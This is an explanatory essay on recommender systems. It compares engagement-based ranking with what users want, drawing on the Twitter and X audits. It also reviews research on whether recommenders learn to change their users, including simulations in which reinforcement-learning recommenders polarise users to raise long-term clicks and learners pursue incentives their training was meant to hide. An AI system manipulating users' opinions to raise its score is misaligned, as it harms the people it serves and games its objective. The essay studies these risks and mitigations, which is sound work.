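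The Brookings brief on Twitter attributes the difference between editors and recommenders to professional norms. Editors and journalists check facts, choose their sources and judge what is newsworthy, and training and peer pressure reinforce these habits. A recommender has no such norms unless somebody builds them into its objective. This distinguishes a feed from a good newspaper, but not from the tabloid in this example, whose editor ignores the norms. Korinek's earlier brief argues that the potential harm is larger because AI lets companies pursue a single objective like engagement far more effectively than before. This is plausible, since the editor prints one front page for everyone, while a recommender can learn what holds each reader's attention. But it makes the feed's problem larger than the tabloid's, not different in kind.

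A better distinction is what the person in charge knows. The editor picked the story about the vicar and can explain why. At a platform, people choose the measure and the software finds the posts that raise it, which may be ones nobody expected or would have chosen. Stray and colleagues write that it is often unclear, even to a system's designers, what values its metrics represent. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said that the platform had grown so complex that the company didn't understand how the 2018 change might backfire. An operator in that position has an alignment problem that the editor doesn't have. But once its researchers have told it which posts the formula favours and what they do to people, and it keeps the formula for the sake of engagement, it is in much the same position as the editor.

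## Why engagement is a poor measure of what people want

Few operators still rank by clicks alone, so the problem of clickbait doesn't show whether today's mix of likes, replies and viewing time also departs from the goals a feed should serve. The usual defence of this mix is that people's behaviour shows what they want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and those that people report when asked "stated". An operator that relies on revealed preferences will conclude that someone who watched forty videos in a row wanted to watch them all.

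Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform that optimizes for engagement to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host, going by behaviour, refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. The same guest might have welcomed a refill of salad, but the host cannot tell the two cases apart by looking at how much was eaten.

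### A user with two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues model this mathematically. They assume an operator that only wants to make its users happy, so any failure in the model comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed. If such an operator can still produce a bad feed, conflict of interest cannot be the whole explanation for bad feeds.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item has some chance of appealing to the impulsive side, and when it does, the user moves on to the next item without reflecting. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to continue by weighing what the items are worth against what the user could be doing instead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's judgement as the user's real preference, which is a choice about ethics as much as psychology.

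Suppose, as a simplification, that after each item users continue with probability p, regardless of their reflective preferences, and that each item takes time the user values at 1. The expected number of items viewed is then 1 + p + p² + …, which equals 1/(1 − p). A feed of items worth 3 each, with p at 0.5, holds the user for 2 items on average and leaves them better off by 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. A feed of items worth 0.2 each, with p at 0.9, holds them for 10 items on average and leaves them worse off by 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8. An operator that compares the feeds by items viewed will choose the second, even though it harms the user.

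A sensible user would eventually stop opening an app like that. The full model allows for this by letting the reflective side decide whether to visit at all. Let v be the average value of an item, W the cost of the time it takes, and q the probability, after each item, that the user still wants more. The user gets value from 1/(1 − q) items on average. The impulsive side then keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items that are worth nothing to them. This gives

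expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the user stays away if the expected benefit is below zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. With v at 3, W at 1 and q at 0.5, raising p has the following effect.

| Moreishness (p) | Expected items viewed | Expected benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
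| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

An operator that tested these feeds in turn would see viewing rise from 2 items to 6 and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if only moreishness varies, the feed that maximises viewing gives the user zero benefit. The same is true in another case they work out, where more moreish items are also somewhat more valuable. The user's benefit can then rise with viewing for a while, but it is still zero in the feed with the most viewing. They connect the collapse to people who use a platform heavily and then abruptly delete their accounts. An operator that wants its business to last would not want that, so in this case viewing time is a poor measure of the operator's goals as well as the user's.

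Better content can produce the same viewing figures. If q for the feed in the top row rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, the user wants to see more items and views 6 on average, with a benefit of 12. The operator's log shows 6 items whether the benefit is 12 or 0. A charity that wrote a browser add-on to re-rank the feed could not tell these cases apart either if it had only the log.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, maximising engagement can give the user close to the best feed available, provided that nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They show that when the most engaging feed is not the best one, it must either be more moreish or hold people for longer with less valuable items. They illustrate the second case with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

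Whether engagement is misleading therefore depends on the content, so an operator has to find out which kind it has. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after they use the app. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. An operator could also ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. It shouldn't simply minimise the difference, though, because people who never open the app also never stay longer than they meant to.

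Kleinberg and colleagues do not fit their theoretical model to any platform's data. They also assume that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them. This assumption makes operators look better, because people who underestimate how long they will stay could keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off.

### Inferring value from several signals

Operators record much more than session length, and some reactions are better evidence than others that a person valued a post. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) proposes a way to work out how much better. It treats value the way psychologists treat depression or intelligence, as something that can't be observed directly but affects many things that can. All three researchers had ties to Twitter at the time, Milli as an intern and Hardt as a paid consultant.

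Their method needs one reaction whose meaning is nearly certain, which they call an anchor. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. They infer the meaning of the other reactions from how often each occurs together with the anchor. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the tweets they don't value and on none of the tweets they do. If they press it on 0.1% of the tweets they have shared, then 5% of the shared tweets were not valued (0.1 divided by 2) and 95% were.

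Inferring what users value from their reactions is harder because the reactions depend on one another. Milli and colleagues fitted a model to three days of Twitter's automated notifications, which tell users, for example, that people they follow have liked a tweet. Many users opened a tweet before deciding that they disliked it, so opened tweets drew more presses of the "See less often" button. When the model ignored this, it gave a probability of 0.316 that a user valued a tweet they had clicked on. Since the model started from 0.5, it was treating a click as evidence against the tweet. When the model accounted for the dependence, the probability rose to 0.652 for a click, 0.772 for watching a video and 0.932 for a reply.

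The model also learned from combinations of actions. When users opened a notification from the phone's home screen and then stayed in the app for a long time, it estimated a probability of 0.906. When they stayed as long after clicking a notification inside the app, the estimate was only 0.641, presumably because they were already there and might have stayed anyway. The usual value model cannot make that distinction because it weights each reaction separately and adds up the results.

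These probabilities depend on several assumptions. For instance, Milli and colleagues assumed that none of the notifications Twitter sent at random were valuable and that half of those its software chose were. They call this part of the method a heuristic that needs care. They checked whether the results were plausible, for example by asking whether sharing a tweet counted for more than clicking on it. They did not compare the results with users' survey answers or report what happened when Twitter used them for ranking, although they list both among the tests such a measure should face.

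The choice of anchor also matters. Milli and colleagues decided against using the like button because people also press it to bookmark tweets or end conversations. "See less often" is flawed too, because someone who cannot resist an argument may reply furiously to a tweet without ever pressing the button, and the model will then count the reply as a sign of value. The figure of 0.932 may include many such replies. The method is still an improvement because it requires a guess about only one button instead of every weight, but that button remains a proxy for what people value.

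### Lerman's "functional misalignment"

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, calls the general problem "functional misalignment", a systematic mismatch between optimising a system to predict observable behaviour accurately and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. The misalignment is "functional" because the system works as its designers intended. This is close to what alignment researchers call a misspecified objective, but Lerman also describes how the mismatch arises and grows.

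According to Lerman, quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A model trained on behaviour therefore mostly learns what sets off quick reactions. People react to what the model shows them, and their reactions become its next training data. Lerman argues that across millions of users, this loop produces polarisation and hostility between groups, and damages mental health.

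Lerman reports no new data, and the evidence cited for these steps is uneven. The loop has good experimental support. In the 2006 MusicLab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts asked people to evaluate songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs took most of the downloads, but they were different songs in different identical copies of the site. A song's quality, as measured in a control group, poorly predicted its success. But MusicLab was a public chart, not a personal feed. For the claim that quick reactions are easier to predict, Lerman draws on the psychology of fast and slow thinking and on studies of a question-and-answer site, where people who had more to read relied more on mental shortcuts. Lerman doesn't measure how much of a feed's training data comes from impulsive reactions. The step to social harm is mostly argument, and Lerman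 acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health.

Lerman also claims that more data and more accurate prediction will not close the gap between engagement and welfare, and may widen it. Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports this only in part, because a better predictor of viewing will find items that trap people when content is moreish, but items they are glad to see when it isn't. Settling the question therefore requires measurements of real feeds, and two audits have compared what a platform's ranking selected with what its users said they wanted or valued.

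### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and covered the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They used this chronological feed as a baseline to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow.

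Participants then read both sets of tweets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them more like it, answering yes, no or indifferent. They also rated the emotions in the tweet and the emotions it made them feel. If they considered the tweet political, they rated how partisan it was and whether it expressed hostility to the other side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

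The table gives some of the differences between Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed. They are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely ratings varied in the chronological feed. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| What participants rated | Twitter's ranking minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
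| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, participants wanted the ones Twitter selected slightly more than the most recent ones. This gain is very small for a system with thousands of inputs, but it contradicts the idea that ranking by engagement generally gives people what they don't want. For political tweets, however, participants wanted Twitter's selections less than the tweets they would have seen in chronological order from accounts they followed. The political tweets Twitter selected were also angrier and more partisan. Engagement therefore diverged from users' stated preferences on politics in particular, as the user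 model would predict if political tweets are more moreish than most.

The participants were younger than Twitter users overall, and more of them were Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a national survey). They may also have tired of answering questions about some twenty tweets, though the researchers excluded anyone who failed attention checks. In case participants had misjudged the tweets, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets for anger, partisanship and hostility, with similar results.

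### X's ranking against users' values

The other audit asked about people's values instead of individual posts. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of nineteen values, which includes caring, tradition, security and concern for all people. Participants reported how much each value mattered to them, and a language model labelled which values the posts in their feeds expressed.

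The baseline was again what people had chosen to follow. A browser extension collected each participant's Following feed and ranked For You feed. The researchers then estimated how much expressing each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in For You. They called this amplification, the extra exposure that ranking gives a post relative to a baseline. Posts expressing rule-following, social security and tradition gained exposure, while posts expressing caring, dependability and concern for all people lost it.

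Finally, the researchers compared each person's ranking of the nineteen values with the values in posts from accounts they followed and with the values that X amplified. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.302 for posts from followed accounts and −0.150 for the values X amplified (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132). People had therefore followed accounts that roughly matched their values, but X's selection from those accounts slightly favored values they ranked lower.

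The average combines very different results for the two parties. The correlation with amplification was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a preregistered replication, it was −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. These results are good evidence of a mismatch for Democrats but weak evidence of one for Republicans, so they don't show that X worked against everyone's values.

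Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. In the day after the researchers collected the feeds, participants mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Among Democrats, the correlation was 0.254 for likes and 0.408 for reposts, but −0.070 for replies. Among Republicans, the correlation for replies was weakly positive, at 0.056. Replies were only 6.8% of these reactions, but Twitter's published 2023 weights gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats reply to posts they object to, a ranker with those weights will show them more such posts, and they may reply to those as well.

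That would be a clear example of the loop Lerman describes, but the study does not establish it. The analysis of reactions used 961 events from 149 people, so if the 6.8% applies to these events, there were only about 65 replies. The researchers did not test the effect of changing the weight on replies, and they write that the mechanism still needs a causal test. Another explanation they consider is that the posts with the most engagement across X tended to express values closer to those of Republicans. The ranker could have learned that pattern even without any replies from Democrats.

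Press accounts sometimes claim more than the paper does. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university summary, says that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they like. The figures for likes and reposts, which made up more than 90% of the reactions, suggest the opposite.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. The tool that produces them comes from earlier work by much of the same team. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people rate the values in 5,211 posts and found that they often disagreed. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they were divided on whether it expressed humility. The team then adapted the labels to how each person reads posts, and people agreed with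 the adapted labels more than they agreed with one another. The labels are therefore usable for averages across hundreds of people, but less reliable for judging any one feed.

Both audits are also older than the ranker X described in January 2026, and the Twitter study predates the company's 2023 release of its code. The January ranker keeps the same basic design, so the same problem could occur, though its size may differ. X may also have changed the part that Epstein and colleagues suspect. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). This is an insider's admission that the measure had been rewarding the wrong thing. Bier also said, without giving data, that X had since multiplied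 the weight on replies to friends' posts by 15, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

### Are stated preferences any better?

Defenders of revealed preference reply that people idealise themselves when asked what they want, as Netflix's users seemed to do when they asked for uplifting documentaries. This objection is stronger against Epstein and colleagues' audit than against the one on Twitter, because it is easy to tell a researcher that you value caring. People have less room to flatter themselves when asked whether they want more tweets like the one in front of them, though some may still be embarrassed to say yes to gossip.

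*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were less likely to choose the ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less, but they felt their time had been better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. If their ideal preferences were merely a pose, they would have little reason to pay for a service that met them. Still, saying they would return is weaker evidence than returning, and the Netflix engineer worried that people would cancel.

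Some stated preferences should not be treated as the reflective preferences in the user model. A reflective preference is what a person endorses on consideration, and a quick answer about the eighteenth tweet in a survey may involve very little consideration. People can also endorse, on reflection, things that look like weakness. A nurse who watches silly videos after a night shift may decide, after careful thought, that they are exactly what she wants.

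Stated preferences can also be biased. Milli and colleagues used their Twitter survey to build a third feed from the ten tweets each participant said they wanted most, out of the twenty or so they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. The researchers caution that they had few tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement, so people might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been any. They also contrast their result with work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced favouritism towards people's own race or religion.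 People may be ashamed of those biases when they think about them, but not of their political ones.

Treating a mismatch of values as a failure raises a related problem. A socialist who wants to know what conservatives are saying will see posts expressing values she doesn't share, so her feed will look misaligned by Epstein and colleagues' measure. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed matched to people's values could become an echo chamber, which he called "very scary". He speculated that many people care about seeing diverse content, and conceded that this may not be among the nineteen values. The problem becomes practical when someone builds such feeds, as Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues did in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) by letting users set the weight of each value.

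### Baselines, returning users and the choice of question

Both audits measure X's ranking against what people follow, but a chronological feed is not neutral. It favours accounts that post often, and people find many of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking can gradually reshape the chronological feed. The ranking can also change what people write, if they learn which tweets do well. A field experiment on X gives some reason to think that such effects last. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that switching on the ranking affected users' opinions, but switching it off had no comparable effect.

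If the ranking has already filled the chronological feed with the kind of tweets it favours, the two feeds will be more alike and the audits will understate the ranking's effect, which helps the critics' case. Another flaw in the Twitter comparison could help the operator's case. About half of the tweets that Twitter considered in 2023 came from accounts the user did not follow, and the chronological feed had none of these. Some of the anger and unwanted politics may therefore have come from showing people tweets from strangers rather than from the order of the tweets. Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at posts from followed accounts, so their figures don't cover the rest of the For You feed.

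A critic can show that engagement departs from what people want by pointing to an available feed that serves those wants better, without needing a neutral baseline. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from people's answers did so almost by definition, since it used the answers to choose the tweets. The chronological feed is stronger evidence because it did better than the engagement-based feed on political tweets while using no information about what people want beyond whom they follow.

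Operators can also point out that people keep coming back even though nobody forces them to. Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment that moved users from a chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks and also found that engagement rose.

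In the user model, a user who can foresee what a visit will be worth returns as long as the benefit is not below zero. In the table of feeds, they return both when the benefit is 4 and when it is 0. Returning therefore shows at most that a feed is no worse for them than having no feed, not that it is better than another feed the operator could have offered. Users who misjudge how long they will stay may return even when the visit leaves them worse off.

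Returning to a platform over months is still better evidence of what people want than a click, because they have more chances to reflect on whether to use it. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve retention, the share of users who stay with a platform. If so, what people say they want and what keeps them coming back are not always in conflict, and an operator that optimises for this week's replies may be failing both to give users what they say they want and to retain them.

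Results also depend heavily on which question a researcher asks. When the same 806 people were asked how tweets made them feel, their answers about happiness favoured Twitter's ranking, while their answers about anger supported its critics. X's users reported that they thought the platform slightly amplified their values, with an average correlation of 0.162 for Republicans and 0.031 for Democrats, but the measured correlations were negative for both. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, one set of recommendations did better when people were asked about enjoyment, and the other did better when they were asked about time well spent.

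Momentary happiness is close to what engagement already captures, and a list of nineteen values is far removed from everyday choices about what to read. Asking users whether they want to see such tweets falls between the two and most directly measures whether the feed does its job. By that standard, Twitter's engagement-based ranking did slightly better than chronological order on tweets in general but worse on political tweets. This result supports a criticism of how the feed handles political posts, but not of the feed as a whole.

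## Whether recommenders learn to change their users

The audits of Twitter and X took people's wants as given and measured how well a ranking served them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that a recommender can also raise its score by changing what people want. For a system that maximises clicks, he wrote, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than just to show posts each user already likes to click on. Predictable users click more reliably on what the system offers them. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so by his account the system learns to make people more extreme. He named the resurgence of fascism as one consequence.

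If he is right, replacing clicks with a better measure would not be enough, because even a system that maximised satisfaction could improve its score by making people easier to satisfy.

His argument combines three claims: exposure to posts changes people's opinions or tastes, a system that caused such changes would score higher on its objective, and systems in use have learned to cause them for that reason. Each claim needs its own evidence, though evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all three. A newspaper can change its readers' politics with no software involved, so the first claim can be true without the other two. The second doesn't imply the third, because a system may never find a strategy that its objective rewards.

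zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, put Russell's passage to a forum of effective altruists. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but was surprised by the claim that systems already did. Changing people is hard, so any gain from it would probably disappear in the noise, next to the much larger gain from showing people what they already want to click on.

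### When changing a user pays

Suppose a user has a 0.5 chance of clicking on any moderate post. A polarising post has only a 0.3 chance of a click, but seeing it raises the user's chance of clicking on each later post to 0.9. A myopic system, which counts only the next post, compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows the moderate post. A system that counts two posts compares 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 with 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 and shows the polarising one. Over ten posts the totals are 5.0 and 8.4. A long-horizon system therefore has an incentive to polarise the user that a myopic system lacks.

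The change in this example is large and immediate. If the polarising post raised later clicks only from 0.5 to 0.51, the system would lose 0.2 of a click now and need more than 20 later posts to come out ahead, or even more with discounting. With γ at 0.9, the later gains total only 0.01 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.09, so polarising the user would be a net loss however many posts follow. With γ at 0.999, they total almost 10, far more than the 0.2 lost.

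The system would also have to detect the effect. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, telling a click rate of 0.51 from one of 0.50 takes about 40,000 users in each group. Large platforms have far more users than that, but the system must also trace the extra clicks to one post among hundreds, shown weeks earlier. In a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gives this difficulty as a reason for doubt, since immediate rewards may outweigh long-term planning if users change slowly and noisily. Sparr's simulations concern operators who deliberately reward a system for moving opinions, and Sparr says they do not prove that this happens now or is even possible with current methods.

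### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

A feed's recommendations affect the data the recommender later receives, though machine learning engineers commonly assume that a model's outputs have no such effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A recommender might cause such a shift by altering what its users like, or by driving some users away and keeping those who are easier to predict. The shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. It becomes a kind of cheating when designers wanted better predictions about their users and the system instead made its user base easier to predict.

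In the paper's terms, an incentive is "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. Russell's claim about objectives requires only that an incentive be present, while his claim about systems in use requires that they pursue it.

Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. In one, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the present score, and cooperating adds a full point to the next one. Always cooperating averages 0 and always defecting averages −0.5, so cooperation is better in the long run. But the researchers trained the program only on its present score, so a myopic program should defect. A program that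 cooperates fails the test, because it has learned to pursue an incentive that its training was supposed to hide.

Simple myopic learners almost always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and duplicates of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. Each copy still trained the same way, but the copies often began to cooperate, which counted as failing. The outer loop compared scores after earlier moves had taken effect, so it kept the copies whose moves had raised their later scores. Larger populations and more frequent selection made failure more common.

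Some learners failed even without an outer loop. With γ set to 0, one standard algorithm kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it often received the point from its last cooperation while cooperating again, and it credited that point to the present move. An operator therefore cannot be sure that a system is myopic just because its engineers set it up to be.

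Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Each article a user saw increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows that selecting among recommenders by accuracy can increase existing drift, but not that real feeds cause drift.

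### A recommender that polarises simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) examined systems trained over many steps. They define user tampering as a recommender manipulating people's opinions as part of a strategy to raise long-term engagement. They analyse it with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. One path leads from a recommendation to the user's reaction and then to the reward, as designers intend. Another leads from the recommendation to the user's opinions, then to reactions to later recommendations, and then to the reward. The system can therefore increase its reward by changing the user's opinions, even though it never observes them.

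Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if that second route can raise the expected reward. They say a system "exploits" it only if the system makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations didn't change preferences. By this definition, a feed that radicalises people as a by-product isn't tampering with them.

They then tested whether a system would exploit the opportunity. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The five users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. The strongly left user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. The simulation also made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side each time they were shown one from the opposing side,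 up to a limit of 0.75. This rule greatly simplified a 2018 finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

The researchers used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward from each choice. With left-wing users, the recommender used about the first quarter of its turns to identify their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they had come to like much more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to shift the centrist user, whom no post could change. The same phases appeared with users whose starting views were not included in training.

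A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. Suppose seven right-wing posts move the strongly left user from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. Each gets 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing post would, a loss of 2.1 clicks in all. The last 15 posts then get 0.35 more clicks each, a gain of 5.25.

However, a much cruder recommender earned similar totals. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy even though a safer one was about as good. But the result also suggests that systematic tampering gained little, even in a simulation designed to reward it. The crude recommender did polarise some users by accident, which will have helped its score. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the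 best strategy, which the versions used in industry may not do. The experiment therefore shows that tampering can be the best strategy when people react in this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans say their highly abstract simulation is less useful for judging whether a commercial system would find that strategy.

### Clicks now or changed users later

A commenter called reallyeli replied to zdgroff with a simpler explanation of why feeds might radicalise people. Extreme posts get clicks today, so a system that maximises clicks shows them. People who see them become more extreme and click on more of them. This loop could change people as much as the process Russell describes, and a myopic system would be enough to produce it.

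Under both explanations, people who use a ranked feed become more extreme and easier to predict, so observing that change cannot show which explanation is right. zdgroff suggested having one group use a recommender and another go without, then checking which group had become more predictable. This would test whether exposure changes people but, as reallyeli objected, not why the system chose the posts it showed them.

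The two explanations predict different choices when getting more clicks now means getting fewer later. reallyeli proposed offering the system a post that people are likely to click on and another that fewer people would click on but that polarises those who do. These are much like the moderate and polarising posts in the worked example. If the system keeps choosing the polarising post (0.3) over the moderate one (0.5), the appeal of extreme posts today cannot be the reason. This test would easily detect the behaviour in Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender, which uses a quarter of its turns to show posts that its users mostly ignore.

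A recommender might still give up clicks for reasons other than changing its users. It might be testing a post with little record, as bandit methods do, or introducing the user to something they will enjoy for its own sake. zdgroff gives the example of showing someone a new YouTube channel, which makes later clicks more likely by giving them information and need not change what they want. To rule out such explanations, reallyeli asked what training would select if extreme posts did not make people more predictable. If it selected the same posts anyway, their effect on predictability would not explain the choice. This test is very close to the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition. It is easy to run in a simulator but impossible with real users, because nobody can hold their opinions fixed. An operator could partly approximate it by training one model on immediate reactions and another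 on later ones, then comparing what each would show the same people.

Nothing that Twitter or X has published about its ranking model requires Russell's explanation. The models predict reactions to the post being ranked, and the angry political tweets that Twitter's ranking favoured in 2023 were likely to draw an immediate reaction.

### Penalising the change, or ignoring it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that operators predict how a recommender would change its users before releasing it. A model trained on records of what people saw and chose infers the preferences behind each choice. It then simulates the same people using a new recommender, step by step, to predict what they would come to prefer.

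To judge the predicted change, Carroll and colleagues compare it with two baselines they consider fairly safe, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop with a random feed. They then estimate how much the user would have valued the chosen items under each baseline. A user who loves everything in today's feed but would have disliked it a month ago, or after a month of random posts, has probably changed because of the recommender. The penalised system maximises the sum of the items' value under the user's present preferences and under both baselines.

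The researchers tested this on simulated users who behaved more predictably once their preferences moved into certain regions. The table gives the total value of the items users chose over a run, judged in each of the three ways.

| Recommender | Present preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
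| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement by 31% over the myopic system, but left people with items that their earlier selves would on balance not have wanted. The penalty largely reversed this effect on what people were shown. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than under the unpenalised long-horizon system, a drop that a commercial operator would notice. It was only 8% lower than under the myopic system, but this still means the penalty removed more engagement than long-horizon training had added.

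The myopic system also moved people's preferences towards the predictable region, though less strongly. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would manipulate its users. Their method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. It penalises welcome changes along with unwelcome ones, because someone who discovers a love of birdwatching through their feed has departed from both baselines.

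*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train a system without having to decide which changes are good. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Political beliefs are one example. The system is trained to count only the rewards that its actions produce other than by changing the delicate part. In the worked example, it would score the later post as if the user's opinions had stayed the same. The polarising post would then be worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, against 1.0 for the moderate one, so even a long-horizon system would choose the moderate post.

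The system can still respond to changes it did not seek. In the paper's illustration, a person is blocking the short way to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, but uses the short way if the person happens to fall in. Similarly, a recommender could show more politics to someone who had taken up politics on their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans had worried that a system relying on a fixed model of the user's preferences would keep recommending what such a person used to like. It is difficult to estimate how preferences would have developed otherwise. Beyond a single step, designers cannot get that estimate from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions.

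Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. It slowed but did not stop the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because simulated users always became more interested in what they saw, and an accurate recommender showed them the same topics repeatedly. Removing the incentive to change people is therefore safe only if they are fairly robust to a system without that incentive. The paper gives the example of a user for whom the most interesting posts also happen to be radicalising. This matches reallyeli's explanation, and a path-specific objective does not prevent it.

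### Long-horizon training in production

Operators have trained systems on users' later behaviour for years. By 2018 Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. Flodorner, another commenter on zdgroff's question, became more concerned on learning this, but said Facebook's paper gave too little detail to tell whether a myopic bandit would have done as well. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that YouTube also explored longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait. Clickbait reduces later visits, so training over a longer horizon can discourage it while rewarding other ways of harming users.

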